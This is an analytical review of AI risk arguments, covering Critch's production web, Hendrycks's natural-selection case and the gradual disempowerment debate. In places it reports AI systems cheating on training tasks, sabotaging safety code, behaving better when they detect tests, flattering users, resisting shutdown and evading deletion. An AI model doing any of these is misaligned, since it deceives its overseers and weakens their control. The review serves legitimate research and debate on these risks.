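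### Whom Critch credits

Critch lists earlier writers on AI who explained risks through processes instead of single agents, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on races, Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk, and Alexander on the "ascended economy". He also credits Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who described such an economy as a product of market forces, and Katja Grace, who described how a business owner and an AI system might both get what they want at everyone else's expense. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, and evidence from Will Hunt that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. He includes Alexander's essay on Moloch because his own stories had reminded several colleagues of it.

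Critch does not mention Marx, Weber or Polanyi. He cites Alexander, who cites Land, who cites Marx, but Critch doesn't say what he took from Alexander, so these citations don't show that any part of his argument came from Marx. He also compares his idea to the sociological concept of a "field", a setting that shapes how its members behave. DiMaggio and Powell, who started from Weber, had helped to develop that concept. Critch says he learned of it only recently, so it probably wasn't the source of his idea.

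### Would an aligned company turn on its owners?

Christiano challenged the production web in the comments below Critch's post. He granted that an automated company that does what its shareholders want will still trade and invest as fast as its rivals, because that makes its shareholders rich. But he could not see why it would then keep the proceeds from them, or let them run out of food and oxygen. He argued that an aligned chief executive would discuss the danger openly with the board. He concluded that the companies in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that research on alignment was the most direct remedy.

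Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might consult the board often at first. The board would find that this slowed the company and would tell the system to act alone, even after it warned them that its decisions would suit them less well. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement, perhaps because competition law prevented it.

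He also warned that small imperfections add up. If each unchecked decision preserved 99.99% of a company's alignment, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions, and practically none after a million. But a board that fully corrected the company after every 1,000 decisions would keep the figure above about 90%, with a thousandth as many consultations as a board that reviewed every decision. Critch's story therefore holds only if even occasional checks are too burdensome or stop working. For Christiano, a system that kept its board happy while drifting from what the board really wanted was a central example of misalignment.

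His question has an answer that involves no misalignment. Suppose there are 100 companies, each with its own group of shareholders. A company can earn 1 million by polluting, which does 10 million of damage spread equally over all 100 groups. Its own shareholders gain 1 million and lose only 100,000, so a company perfectly loyal to them pollutes. If all 100 companies pollute, each group gains 1 million and loses 10 million. Christiano accepted that aligned systems would not automatically succeed at bargaining. But shareholders with honest AI advisers would at least know what was happening, and could ask for a law, as the Staffordshire potters did.

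Carl Shulman, who had worked on the early model of AI races, thought governments would act. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion, so a few governments could restrain companies almost everywhere. Shulman expected that if honest AI advisers warned these governments of human extinction, they would respond as they had to the danger of nuclear war, with more urgency than they had shown on climate change. He acknowledged that this could fail if AI let small states or companies match the great powers first.

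Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Both figures were personal judgements, not results from a model.

They also disagreed about how much competitors could gain by neglecting people. Christiano argued that people who saved 95% of their income, when the average was 99%, would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller than he estimated if wealth grows in proportion to the share of returns its owners reinvest.

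| Share of returns reinvested, when the average is 99% | Part of their original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Even the owners in the last row would be about 100 times richer than before, if their property remained safe. Christiano thought competition would do most of its harm through war or insecure property rights, so he wanted to discuss treaties that could prevent them.

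Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when groups that cared only about power might cooperate more easily because their goals were simple and similar. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American company that shared its methods freely with Chinese companies would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would not favour that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal.

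Christiano's argument is stronger here, because Critch never gives a convincing reason why companies that neglect people would outgrow companies that look after them and reinvest nearly as much. Critch is more persuasive on why boards would hand over control to a system before they knew whether it was reliable. Shulman agreed that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Shah thought the story would become much less plausible if people solved either the alignment or the coordination problem, and Critch agreed.

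### The 2023 restatement

Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (2023), written with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. *TASRA* classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. It puts the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is mainly responsible for the technology. It also cites an 1863 letter by Samuel Butler, who later linked machines to competition, as among the first works to recognise the danger of advanced AI.

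In the 2021 version, the companies roughly maximised production, but in the new version they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which they have learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes it easier to see why they might neglect their shareholders, because human executives sometimes expand a company for the sake of their own status, and a system trained on their decisions could learn to do the same.

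Critch and Russell also distinguish the pressure on a company to automate its own work from the pressure to deal with other automated companies. Suppose a deal takes ten alternating replies, and a person takes a day to reply while a machine takes a minute. Two human-run companies need ten days. They need about five days if one of them automates, and ten minutes if both do. A company that keeps its human negotiators therefore delays its partners too, and automated companies have more reason to avoid it as more companies automate.

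Another of their stories depends much less on competition. Employers use an algorithm to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People it marks as risky struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm and investigate unemployed people more often, so the arrests seem to confirm its predictions. An employer with no competitors might use such a tool just to avoid trouble, so structural risk is a wider category than competitive compulsion. Critch and Russell recommend regulation in both cases, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

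### What researchers thought in 2021

In June 2021, between Critch's post and its restatement, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several explanations: a takeover by a single superintelligent system, each of Christiano's two stories, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

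On average, respondents gave the scenarios roughly equal weight. Many had clear favourites, but they disagreed about which scenario deserved the most. Both of Christiano's stories therefore had serious support among specialists, but neither was the majority view. The survey did not list the production web separately. Its question also assumed that a catastrophe had happened, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought one was. The respondents were a small group of people who already worked on these risks, and they answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

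## Natural selection among AI agents: Hendrycks and his critics, from 2023

In Critch's stories, competition decides which automated companies grow. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that it will also decide which AI systems spread, and that the most successful ones will tend to be selfish. His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.
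2. Competition between companies and between armed forces will create such a population of AI agents and make the selection strong.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. So the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish.

The three conditions in the first step come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks calls them variation, retention and differential fitness, where fitness means how widely something spreads. None of them requires genes, so they can apply to languages, car designs or software.

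AI agents probably meet all three conditions. Companies and armies adapt them to different jobs, so they vary. Developers build new agents by copying or modifying old ones, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. People also adopt some agents far more than others. But meeting the conditions doesn't show how much selection will matter. Hendrycks thinks the strength of selection depends on how many different agents there are, how fast they adapt and how hard their users compete.

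Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon die out. Similarly, an agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn its owner more. An agent that is hard to switch off is also likely to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

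Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, and by that standard the tractors that replaced farm horses were selfish too. It is therefore easier to accept that influential AI agents will be selfish in his sense than that they will deceive people or seize power.

### A compliant agent and a self-serving one

Hendrycks supports the first step with the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970. He doesn't write it out, but it is short:

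Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's score for some trait, z̄ is the average score, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ is its average. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in score between an agent and its copies, and E means the average over all agents. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes between agents and their copies.

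Suppose there are 90 compliant agents, which score 0, and 10 self-serving ones, which score 1. Each compliant agent leaves one copy. Each self-serving agent leaves 1.2 on average, perhaps because it hides its mistakes, so customers think it is more reliable. Agents then leave 1.02 copies on average, and the covariance between score and number of copies is 0.018. The self-serving share rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

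Now suppose developers catch 20% of the self-serving copies and retrain them to be compliant. The second term is −0.024/1.02, or about −2.4 points, so the share falls to 9.4%. The table shows what happens if this continues.

| Self-serving copies retrained | Share after 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 24% | 38% | 40% |
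| 20% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

Developers can therefore stop self-serving agents from spreading without catching every one. But if fiercer competition raises the number of copies from 1.2 to 1.5, retraining 20% is no longer enough, and self-serving agents settle at 40% of the population. If customers notice the hidden mistakes and switch to compliant agents, the covariance becomes negative and selection favours compliance. The equation holds in all these cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

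### What is new in the argument

In Marx's account, competition selects among factories, and in Tilly's, among states. Hendrycks applies selection to AI systems themselves, which can spread even if their owners do badly. In his example of web browsers, Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but Microsoft survived. It later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the design spread to the rival company. An AI agent could similarly spread through an industry because every firm copies it, even if all the firms would be better off without it.

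Selection among agents could also be much faster than selection among firms. A company may take years to fail, but an agent could be copied and altered in minutes. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. He expects AI agents to need people less and less, unlike Samuel Butler's machines, which needed people to do their struggling for them.

Hendrycks doubts that cooperation will protect us. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and natural selection can favour such generosity if the neighbours return it, share the giver's genes or belong to the giver's group when it competes with others. He thinks these mechanisms could make AI agents cooperate with one another while leaving people out, because highly capable agents would gain little from our help and would have more in common with each other than with us.

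*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how selection could instead favour partnerships between humans and AI. If parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to devices assigned to the children, an algorithm that helped a family raise more children would spread with them. But one commercial model can serve millions of unrelated people, and developers replace it long before those people's children grow up, so somebody would have to impose a very different system of inheritance.

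### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several imperfect safeguards, hoping each will catch some of what the others miss. Developers could reward agents for balancing the values of many people. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate program that blocks an agent's harmful actions, and use other AI systems to inspect how the agent reaches its decisions.

Hendrycks also suggests an AI "Leviathan", named after Hobbes's sovereign, in which many agents with different goals jointly restrain any that seek power. It would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the agents colluded against people. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft and to refrain for several decades from giving AI systems rights. His most ambitious proposal is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive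 pressures", which would weaken the selection those pressures cause.

### People choose which AIs spread

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had given a string of verbal arguments where he needed a formal model, though evolutionary biology and economics both have plenty he could have adapted. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people recommend AI systems that please them and that few look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to reflect that people can make contracts that reward an AI system for good work, as they do with employees.

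The first fact could reverse the sign of the covariance in the example above. But a system can please people without serving them well, and Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. The second works only while people can tell whether the AI system has done the work and control something it wants.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich developed the point about human choice into the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these conditions are minimal and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases in biology, small random changes accumulate and nobody plans the result, whereas AI engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from their competitors.

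Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have made most of them friendly. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) calls an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by that test, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Developers who find a chatbot encouraging suicide try to train the behaviour out of it. Boudry expects selfishness to evolve only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

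Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argued that developers are under selection too, so they often choose whatever keeps them competitive. A developer who builds a docile but less effective agent may lose customers to one who doesn't.

This reply is itself an argument that competition compels, so it holds only if docility puts a developer at a disadvantage and competition is strong enough for that disadvantage to matter. If customers want docile agents and can recognise them, competition will make developers breed for docility faster, as it would with dog breeders whose customers have small children. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect strong competition but does not measure it.

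Both sides use aviation as an example. Boudry credits its safety record mainly to passengers, who avoid dangerous airlines. Hendrycks credits the American regulator, which must approve aircraft before they enter service, and notes that commercial aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95% over twenty years. Passenger choice and regulation probably both helped. Crashes are also harder to hide than deception by an AI agent, which a customer may never discover.

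### From breeding to going feral

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), take a position between the two. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objection to comparing AI systems with domestic animals. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't affect human control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the same kind of ability people rely on to stay in control.

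Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write software and spend money has many more ways to avoid control.

Müller and colleagues think that when anyone can download and modify a model, the conditions are more like ecology than animal breeding, because hobbyists and criminals can select for whatever they like. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, even if there are many of them and their tastes differ. He is right that the selection isn't blind, but a person who breeds an agent to evade security filters may produce much the same agent as blind selection would.

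If agents did reproduce on their own, attempts to delete them could favour the ones that were hardest to find. Suppose a million copies include 1,000 of an elusive variant, and each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones. After two sweeps about 350 copies remain, 71% of them elusive, and any new population would start mostly from those. Boudry accepts this danger but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

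Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when an AI system had become able to evolve dangerously.

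### Which traits win in practice

Some recent experiments test whether deceptive or flattering AI systems do better. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They trained the two models on the preferences of another language model, which played the audience. The figures below are relative increases from their main results.

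| Task | Gain in success | Increase in dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The results suggest that dishonesty can help win an audience, but the audience was simulated and no model forced another out of the market. A monopolist that trained its model on the same audience's approval might have got a similar result.

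In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. Yet participants rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is good evidence that customers can favour a harmful trait, though flattery is very different from seeking power.

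OpenAI's GPT-4o shows selection working both for and against an AI system. In April 2025 the company released an update to it that had done well in trials with users, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted that emotional attachment would make some AI systems harder to remove. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February.

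Faulty training can make a model behave worse even without market pressure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

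The training selected among one model's possible behaviours, as in Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns. The reward for cheating stayed the same when the instructions changed, so knowing what a process rewards isn't enough to predict what kind of agent it will produce.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems whose goal is to score well in training or to be deployed. It argues that many would have goals limited to their current task and would take little to satisfy, which supports Cowen's idea of contracts. But they might also do careless work wherever nobody could check it, and an outsider could bribe them as easily as their developer could. Redwood also warns that an ambitious goal might spread between running copies through shared memory. That would be closer to selection among agents, because the goal could spread without further training.

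Boudry cites a claim that competition has made models better aligned, since newer ones score higher on alignment tests. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research improved such scores by training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Hendrycks had warned of the same problem, using the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

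## Gradual disempowerment and its critics, 2025 to 2026

Suppose developers solved this problem, and every AI system honestly did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control of the economy, culture and the state, slowly and for good. The paper has six authors: Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They make six claims:

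1. Large systems such as economies and governments now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People control these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
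5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most. A tyrant who cares only about tax revenue still has a reason to keep his subjects healthy enough to work. The paper calls this protection implicit alignment, and people rarely notice it because no society has had to do without it. Explicit control also partly depends on it. Shoppers without wages have little to spend, and fear of a general strike may deter a government from ignoring an election.

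### How competition enters

A company that keeps its human staff after AI has become cheaper and better is like the capitalist in Marx who falls behind his competitors. Workers may also speed up the change, since few will spend years training for a job they expect to disappear.

Governments also compete, and a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that automates. Fear of other states therefore gives it a reason to automate first. As it automates, it needs fewer citizens to pay taxes, run offices or serve in the army.

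Culture is the least familiar case. AI systems that produce songs, report news and provide companionship compete for attention with people, who work more slowly. Until now, even a harmful idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, could survive only by finding converts, and they have almost died out. AI systems could keep repeating an idea no matter how much it harmed the people who believed it.

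Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to be replaced by people who don't. They also doubt that people could use one system to correct another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but automated companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change was good. The mill-owners of 1847 also had money, but Parliament included landowners who disliked them.

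In this argument, competition explains only why people would hand over work and decisions to AI. Once nobody needed them, people would struggle to take these back. Even a world government without rivals could stop needing its subjects.

### When a government doesn't need its people

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and little from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues think a state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would also have little reason to listen to its citizens.

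Suppose a country has 100 workers who each produce 10 a year. Its ruler cares only about revenue and taxes them at 20%. Schooling costs him 1 a year per worker and raises each worker's output by 6. Now suppose the value of everything people produce falls by 90%, while the ruler gains a large income from oil or AI.

| | People produce the income | Oil or AI produces the income |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work | 200 | 20 |
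| Other revenue | 0 | 1,980 |
| Extra tax from schooling one worker, at a cost of 1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Revenue lost if everyone stops work | 100% | 1% |

In the first case the ruler pays for schools purely out of greed. In the second he could afford them twenty times over, but he loses money on every pupil, and he can ignore a strike.

Real rentier states vary widely. Kuwait has given its citizens public jobs and free health care without taxing their incomes, although its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Oil made Equatorial Guinea for a time one of Africa's richest countries per person, but most of its people stayed poor. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing oil income had not generally made them less democratic.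 Ross answered that the effect dates mainly from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries.

These states also never stopped needing people. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's production by more than half, and the following February the army declared itself neutral and let the Shah's last government fall. A ruler with automated wells and automated soldiers would have faced neither problem. Rentier states are therefore a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and even their results are mixed. The United States is still far from being a rentier state, because about 84% of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes.

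### What is new in the argument

Marx's factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and Tilly's kings had to bargain with the people who supplied money and soldiers. Polanyi's double movement also depends on people having some power to push back. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI removes the source of that power by making employers and states less dependent on people.

Other writers had made parts of this argument. Alexander listed the need to satisfy customers and workers among the things that hold competition back, and Critch and Krueger warned that automated corporations might one day need nothing from people. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument about states, which they called "the intelligence curse" after the supposed curse of oil. Kulveit and colleagues go further by applying the argument to the economy, culture and the state together.

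Krueger is the firmest link to the earlier work, having co-written both the 2020 paper with Critch and this one. The 2025 paper also cites Christiano's story of society going out with a whimper, Critch's production web and Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, and it uses Tilly to explain why states came to need their subjects. Its account of states under pressure closely resembles the work of Dafoe and MacInnes, and Bostrom and Hanson had already imagined economies that did not need ordinary people.

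The older tradition is much less visible. Neither the abstract nor the six claims mention Marx, Weber, Polanyi or Ostrom. The argument doesn't depend on any of them, though it strikingly resembles Weber's fear of officials whom nobody can do without.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first claim, suggesting that society is already less well aligned than the original paper assumes. If so, dependence on AI could take hold faster. Implicit alignment failed in Cambodia, where about a fifth of the population died under the Khmer Rouge even though the regime depended on people to grow rice.

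### Would owners lose control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gave the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either involve misaligned AI or end with a small number of people in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

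Davidson begins with money. If AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but by default they still own the AI. They could have AI systems invest for them, much as they use fund managers today. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. If an automated economy produced 1,000 and AI systems received 400 of it, a 50% tax would leave people with 800. He also expects AI wages to fall close to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers, so AI systems would have little to save.

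Kulveit replied that property and redistribution both depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson pointed out that property already depends on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a person who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because it shows that relying on any other source of income is riskier for people who can no longer work. But it shows only that owners would have nothing to fall back on if they lost their property, not that they would lose it.

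The same person noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But AI systems would face at least as many legal obstacles, so the example mainly supports Davidson's own prediction that wealth will end up with a few well-connected people.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about culture. Davidson argued that AI might supply most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sold. He added that people who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what customers want. His example was anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he said influence Elon Musk even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them.

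Another commenter doubted that a large advantage in production would determine which message people chose. Even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that might be enough to fill people's attention with material as entertaining as the rest, and people could then choose the message they preferred. This is plausible if people can easily find that 1%, but a company that controlled what appeared on their screens could make it much harder to find.

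### Kings and their advisers

Davidson's strongest objection was that he couldn't see why the people leading the AI race would compete until they had all lost power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If alignment works, each of these people can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where the race is heading. They also deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach an agreement.

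Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much such people control. He compares them to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large influence on the rates and could spend the money, but today "His Majesty's" revenue service takes no orders from the king. AI systems that served an institution could similarly leave its nominal head with nothing to do but sign documents. If they obeyed the president personally instead, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that.

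A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power through slow, unnoticed change. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The history supports the objection about how power changed hands, but it also supports Kulveit on the narrower point that an office can keep its name, income and ceremonies after its holder has lost control of it.

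Honest advice might not help a leader who doesn't mind the outcome. One of the paper's authors imagined someone accepting a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI system would take full control. A person who discounts the future at 3% a year values a loss a century away at about 5% of its size. If some leaders took such deals and gained an advantage, others might have to follow to keep any power. The author also pointed out that even leaders who all wanted an agreement could fail to settle how to divide the benefits.

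The same author expected safer AI to perform much worse than less safe AI. People who knew how to build a trustworthy adviser might then still use a less trustworthy one, because the competitive disadvantage would otherwise be too great. This is the ordinary argument that competition compels, and it is the authors' best reply to Davidson, but it depends on the size of the performance gap, which they did not estimate.

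Davidson tried to improve the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling adapted systems. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful answers on awkward subjects, and eventually their own managers have no truthful system to consult. Rival governments also can't verify each other's AI. To check a Chinese system, an American one would have to inspect its code and training data, but China would refuse because it couldn't verify the American system either.

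He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still not very likely, since companies could keep truthful models for internal use. He also thought a gradual danger would give people time to understand and respond to it. Meanwhile, millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so moderate misalignment might not last for years. He objected to treating every handover as a loss, because a well-aligned system might govern better than people.

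His preferred diagnosis still offers most people little reassurance. If a thousand owners and officials kept all the power, the other eight billion people would lose about as much influence as they do in Kulveit's story. But the remedy would be different, because a thousand people can change their minds, and others can try to persuade, sue or overthrow them.

### Income and autonomy

Much of Davidson's case is economic, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned this style of reasoning in general. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), he defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. Ngo thinks political power depends more on what would happen in the worst case than on what pays best at present, which is what economists usually consider.

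One of his examples is American trade with China. Buying cheaper goods made Americans richer, but he says it also left most of the country's military supply chains dependent on a rival. Another is a tax on the value of land. The owner of a community hall would pay as much as a shop owner would on the same site, and so might have to close the hall or make money from it.

Ngo lists "owning galaxies" among the economic ideas about advanced AI that he distrusts. By his standard, people with an enormous income from machines they could neither run nor defend themselves against would be rich but not autonomous. They would be safe only while the machines, or whoever commanded them, kept paying. Kulveit's side can use this standard to express its worry about property more clearly.

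Several readers replied that Ngo was attacking an outdated version of economics, since economists have studied trust, national identity and credible threats for decades. He conceded that economic thinkers had predicted well how AI would spread and how much money would flow into it. His examples also make it easy to overlook that a country that made everything at home would be harder to blackmail, but its people would be poorer every year.

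### If people remain useful

Davidson and Kulveit assume that AI will replace people in nearly all work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

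If they are right, people will keep much of their bargaining power because companies and governments will still need them. Businesses also have a reason to keep AI under control, since an unreliable system can cost them more than it saves. Self-driving cars fit this view. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, after a fatal crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

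The disagreement is largely about whether a person working with AI will do better than AI alone. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone for some years after the world champion's defeat in 1997, but today the person adds little. Most jobs are far less clearly defined than chess, and customers may want a human being or the law may require one. However, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that staff at the companies that build AI already review almost none of what internal agents do. These companies are unusually eager and skilled users of AI, so hospitals and town councils may follow much later.

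Slow adoption would not by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument is more about the direction of change than its speed. But people who still had their jobs could use the extra decades to strike, vote and write laws. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a related objection, that such gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Wars, financial crises or public revolt could interrupt that progress, as Polanyi would have expected. Such events, especially wars, could also tempt governments to automate faster.

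### Measuring who decides

To settle these questions, researchers need a way to tell whether people are losing influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together decide a matter whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

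Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Their summary includes no measurements of real institutions, but a committee that decides by majority vote illustrates the idea.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of them | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
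| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe the change from the first row to the second as human disenfranchisement, because fewer people take part. The last two rows show AI enfranchisement. In the third, people can win without AI only if they all agree, and in the fourth they can't win without it. AI can also gain influence without a vote, by choosing which options the committee sees. If software shortlisted two of fifty proposals for a committee of five people, the table would show no loss of human influence.

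Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be made up of AI systems, but it could also be a junta or one president, so the model covers both Kulveit's fear and Davidson's.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence) and separately scores the chance of recovering it. People with little influence today are not permanently disempowered if they have a realistic way to regain it. The score does not measure how influence is divided among people, so a dictatorship could score quite well. Two months after RAND published its model, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that clearly defined gradual disempowerment, which suggests that the field has not settled on one.

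Two other papers describe how people might lose influence even without much competition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) begins with public outrage that jumps from issue to issue, making human deliberation look inefficient. Officials hand more decisions to AI, lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually can't challenge the results. An institution with no rivals could do this just to save money.

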